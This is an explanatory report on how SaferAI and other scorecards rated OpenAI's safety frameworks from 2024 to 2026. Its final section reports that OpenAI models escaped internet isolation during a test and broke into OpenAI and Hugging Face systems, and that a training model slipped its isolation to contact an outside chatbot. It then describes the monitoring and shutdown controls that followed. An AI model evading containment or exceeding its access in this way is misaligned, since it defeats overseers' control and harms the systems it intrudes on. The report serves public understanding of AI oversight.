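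Under version 2, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". SaferAI cited this clause when it gave OpenAI 50% for having people who can challenge management. That score tied for the highest on the criterion, which suggests that strong internal challenge is rare in the industry.

SaferAI wanted better advice from a group with outside members, while the Institute wanted the group's judgement to bind the company, which would make the group a decision-maker. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of executives responsible for AI, technology risk and legal matters, is closer to what the Institute wanted. SaferAI scored that board at 90% as a management risk committee but gave G42 nothing for an advisory committee, and scored OpenAI the other way round.

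The case for making the group's decisions binding is that leaders face the most pressure to release a model when a competitor is ahead or a launch date is close. If they can overrule the group, it has the least influence when it matters most. The case against is that a company may need one person who is clearly responsible for a decision, and a group with a veto could be too slow in an emergency. A veto might also achieve little if the group's members all work for the chief executive they are supposed to restrain. SaferAI's request for outside members would help with that, so the two proposals are stronger together.

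OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision, which weakens the case for a veto but does not remove it, because the board's committee has to learn of a disagreement and act in time. Version 2 promises the committee "visibility into processes" and allows it to demand reports, so the committee still has to seek out some of the information itself.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time of SaferAI's study, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, also had the final say. But before deploying a model, they had to send their decision, the evidence and any internal or external feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI could promise to send similar material to its Safety and Security Committee before deployment, without giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto.

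## Did OpenAI's rewritten framework score better, and what do such scores measure?

OpenAI replaced the Beta in April 2025, and SaferAI gave the new version 33% that July. The 2024 score of about 1.6 out of 5 equals 32%. SaferAI changed its method between the two ratings, so the similar scores do not show that OpenAI's risk management stayed the same.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the "weak" rating. TIME's coverage of the second round quoted nobody from OpenAI, though it did quote a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who objected that such reports leave out much of that company's safety work. OpenAI's closest thing to a reply was an update on its voluntary commitments, published on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit that was the deadline for the promises made in Seoul. The update cited the Beta, the same document SaferAI had marked down, as evidence that OpenAI had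 a safety framework.

### What OpenAI changed in version 2

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below after mitigation | For a "high" model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
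| At "critical" | Development continues only if mitigations bring the score down to "high" | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Timing of tests | Includes every doubling of effective compute | Before each major deployment, and during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk |

OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because its staff had not used them in practice. That reason is a little odd, because "medium" was the highest score at which a model could be released under the Beta.

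OpenAI now tracks an area only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and now handles it through usage policies and misuse investigations. Five other areas became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

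SaferAI gave OpenAI credit for publishing these criteria, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the study SaferAI released in December 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), noted that OpenAI had not explained why the excluded areas failed them. The requirement that a danger be measurable is also questionable, because a danger that nobody can yet measure may be just as large as a measurable one.

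The biggest change is in what OpenAI must do before releasing a dangerous model. Under the Beta, OpenAI could release M, the imagined model that helps beginners make a known biological weapon, only after getting its score down to "medium". Under version 2, M stays "high". The staff list the ways someone could use M to cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard must work and how to measure that. They put the results and an estimate of the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards sufficient and leadership agrees, OpenAI can release M with its abilities intact.

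This removes one of SaferAI's worries about the Beta, that OpenAI might keep adjusting a model until it happened to pass the test. But "sufficiently" remains vague because OpenAI did not publish the level of performance it would require of a safeguard, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past a refusal. No company scored above 10% for measurable standards of this kind.

SaferAI praised other parts of version 2. It gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how testers would draw out a model's full abilities and 75% for describing what safeguards against misuse must achieve, the highest score on each criterion. But OpenAI got 10%, the lowest score, for stating how secure its models must be against theft. SaferAI had asked for a clear security standard in January 2024.

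### The clause about rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a "high" or "critical" model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

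A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a reckless company has already given everyone a dangerous tool, strict limits on OpenAI's version may protect few people and mostly drive customers to that company. Stelling and colleagues objected that such provisions tie a company's standards to what the rest of the industry does rather than to the amount of risk. Anthropic had a similar clause.

An example with invented numbers shows what worried them. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack to 1%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.05 percentage points. The increase is small relative to 1%, but it is an extra 1-in-2,000 chance every year, which OpenAI might never have accepted on its own. Several companies could each make the same argument in turn. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum standard, but the least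 careful company determines how low that standard is. If OpenAI published a risk tolerance, outsiders could compare the adjustment with a fixed limit.

### SaferAI's second and third sets of scores

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | About 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About twice Meta's | 20% | 20% |
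| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The July figures come from TIME, which reported that no company did better than "weak". Anthropic had therefore lost its "moderate" label, partly because it had removed commitments on insider threats days before releasing new models. The 2024 figures are too rough for fine comparisons. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, which implies about 28%. But TIME wrote that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place, so Google DeepMind must have been ahead of OpenAI in 2024.

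Between the first two rounds, SaferAI replaced its scales from 0 to 5 with 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% for a practice the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary one. It also began rating governance. In the first round it had considered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), but in the second it read only the safety framework.

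Governance made almost no difference to OpenAI's average. The narrower scope of the assessment probably mattered more, because any credit OpenAI had earned in 2024 for the test results it publishes with its major models no longer counted. If OpenAI lost that credit and still scored about the same, its framework may well have improved. But the criteria changed too, and nobody can separate that effect from changes in the framework without scoring the Beta version under the new method.

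In 2025, OpenAI scored 32% for risk identification, the best of the twelve companies, largely because it divides the dangers of autonomous models into several kinds. Every company scored between 0% and 10% for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. SaferAI's main complaint of 2024 still applied, because OpenAI scored just 16% for setting a risk tolerance, though only Meta scored higher, at 22%.

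Overall scores in the December study ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. OpenAI's 33% looks better against that figure than against 100%, since nobody in the industry had yet written down a good answer for many of the criteria.

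SaferAI revised the study in March 2026 but does not appear to have issued a new rating that year. Its latest score for OpenAI therefore predates everything the company published from May 2026 on.

### What a score of 33% captures

Stelling and colleagues warned that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their example of a company doing less was xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. SaferAI's method would give OpenAI the same score whichever account is right, because it counts only what is in the framework.

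A second limitation is that SaferAI checked whether a company had described a practice, not whether the practice was good. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model stays below it. SaferAI had made this complaint about the Beta's limits, and it may be the more serious criticism, but the 33% score cannot reflect it.

The scoring also involves judgement. SaferAI gives 25% when a company "partially" addresses a criterion and 50% when it does so "moderately", and reasonable people could disagree about which word fits. Some governance criteria each make up 2.5% of the total, so moving one from 25% to 50% adds about 0.6 points. Two such changes would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI had several researchers review the scores and published its reasons for each, so readers can check them, but a one-point gap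 is still too small to be meaningful. Differences in judgement are much less likely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI and the median company.

### Why other scorecards disagree

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's framework a D- in December 2024. This is fairly close to SaferAI's assessment, though it sounds harsher than "weak". SaferAI's score of 32% would be a fail at many American universities. Wang, Huang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first, with 83%, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

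The results differ mostly because the two groups used different standards. Wang and colleagues asked how far companies had kept promises they had made to the US government, while SaferAI asked how close they came to risk management in industries such as nuclear power. A company that keeps modest promises will do well on the first test and poorly on the second. The Seoul commitments tracker run by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, is closer to the first kind of test, because OpenAI could meet those commitments without naming a risk tolerance.

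Scorecards also use different evidence. In December 2025, SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which covers many more of a company's safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework contained firmer commitments, while Google DeepMind's used hedges such as "if deemed necessary". SaferAI penalised the hedging and gave no credit for Google DeepMind's safety research.

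In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall, second to Anthropic's 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek cautioned that these grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use, and neither do SaferAI's.

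### California's law and the Frontier Governance Framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to comply with this law and with EU rules. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

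The new framework addresses some of SaferAI's complaints. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without explaining why. OpenAI now promises to review the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that judgement. The list of dangers again includes manipulation and loss of control over a model.

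Much of the rest has changed little. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but the upper two tiers for biological and cyber threats repeat the "high" and "critical" thresholds of version 2 almost word for word. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined tiers for it, and it still does not specify a risk tolerance.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any major model released since May, including Astra. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. The company said it was confident it had complied.

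OpenAI's wording can be read in favor of either side. The company promised to review the tiers before accepting a risk, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. It did not clearly promise to publish the tier itself, and it said it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody yet knew what would count as a violation.

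The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law. Forlini quoted the watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, who pointed out that companies write the rules themselves and only have to follow them. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. SaferAI's ratings reward firm commitments instead, but companies aren't fined for a poor rating.

### What OpenAI changed after a model escaped

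In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through an internal service for downloading software components, and broke into part of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a careful reader scoring version 2 of the framework could not have found that weakness.

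OpenAI responded in August by pausing some training and starting to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "critical". Astra reached that level in September, and OpenAI described the required safeguards in a separate announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished rewrite by early December.

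The fullest account of the new controls is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarised the details:

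- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models keep trying to break out.
- Before staff can use a model in their daily work, where it may reach the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.
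- Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Afterwards it looks for misuse across accounts.

These measures address SaferAI's complaint that OpenAI lacked a clear plan to contain a fast-moving danger. On 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI says it now halts such a job automatically when it detects internet access, and that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, which partly meets SaferAI's request for incident reporting.

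SaferAI's complaint about risk tolerance bears on safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that OpenAI is working towards. In September OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework for this. A good safety case would have to state how much risk is acceptable, so OpenAI would find it hard to write one without settling the question SaferAI raised in 2024.

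OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The assessors could still find problems that SaferAI, working from documents, would miss, but their task is narrower than the audit of the whole framework that SaferAI wanted.
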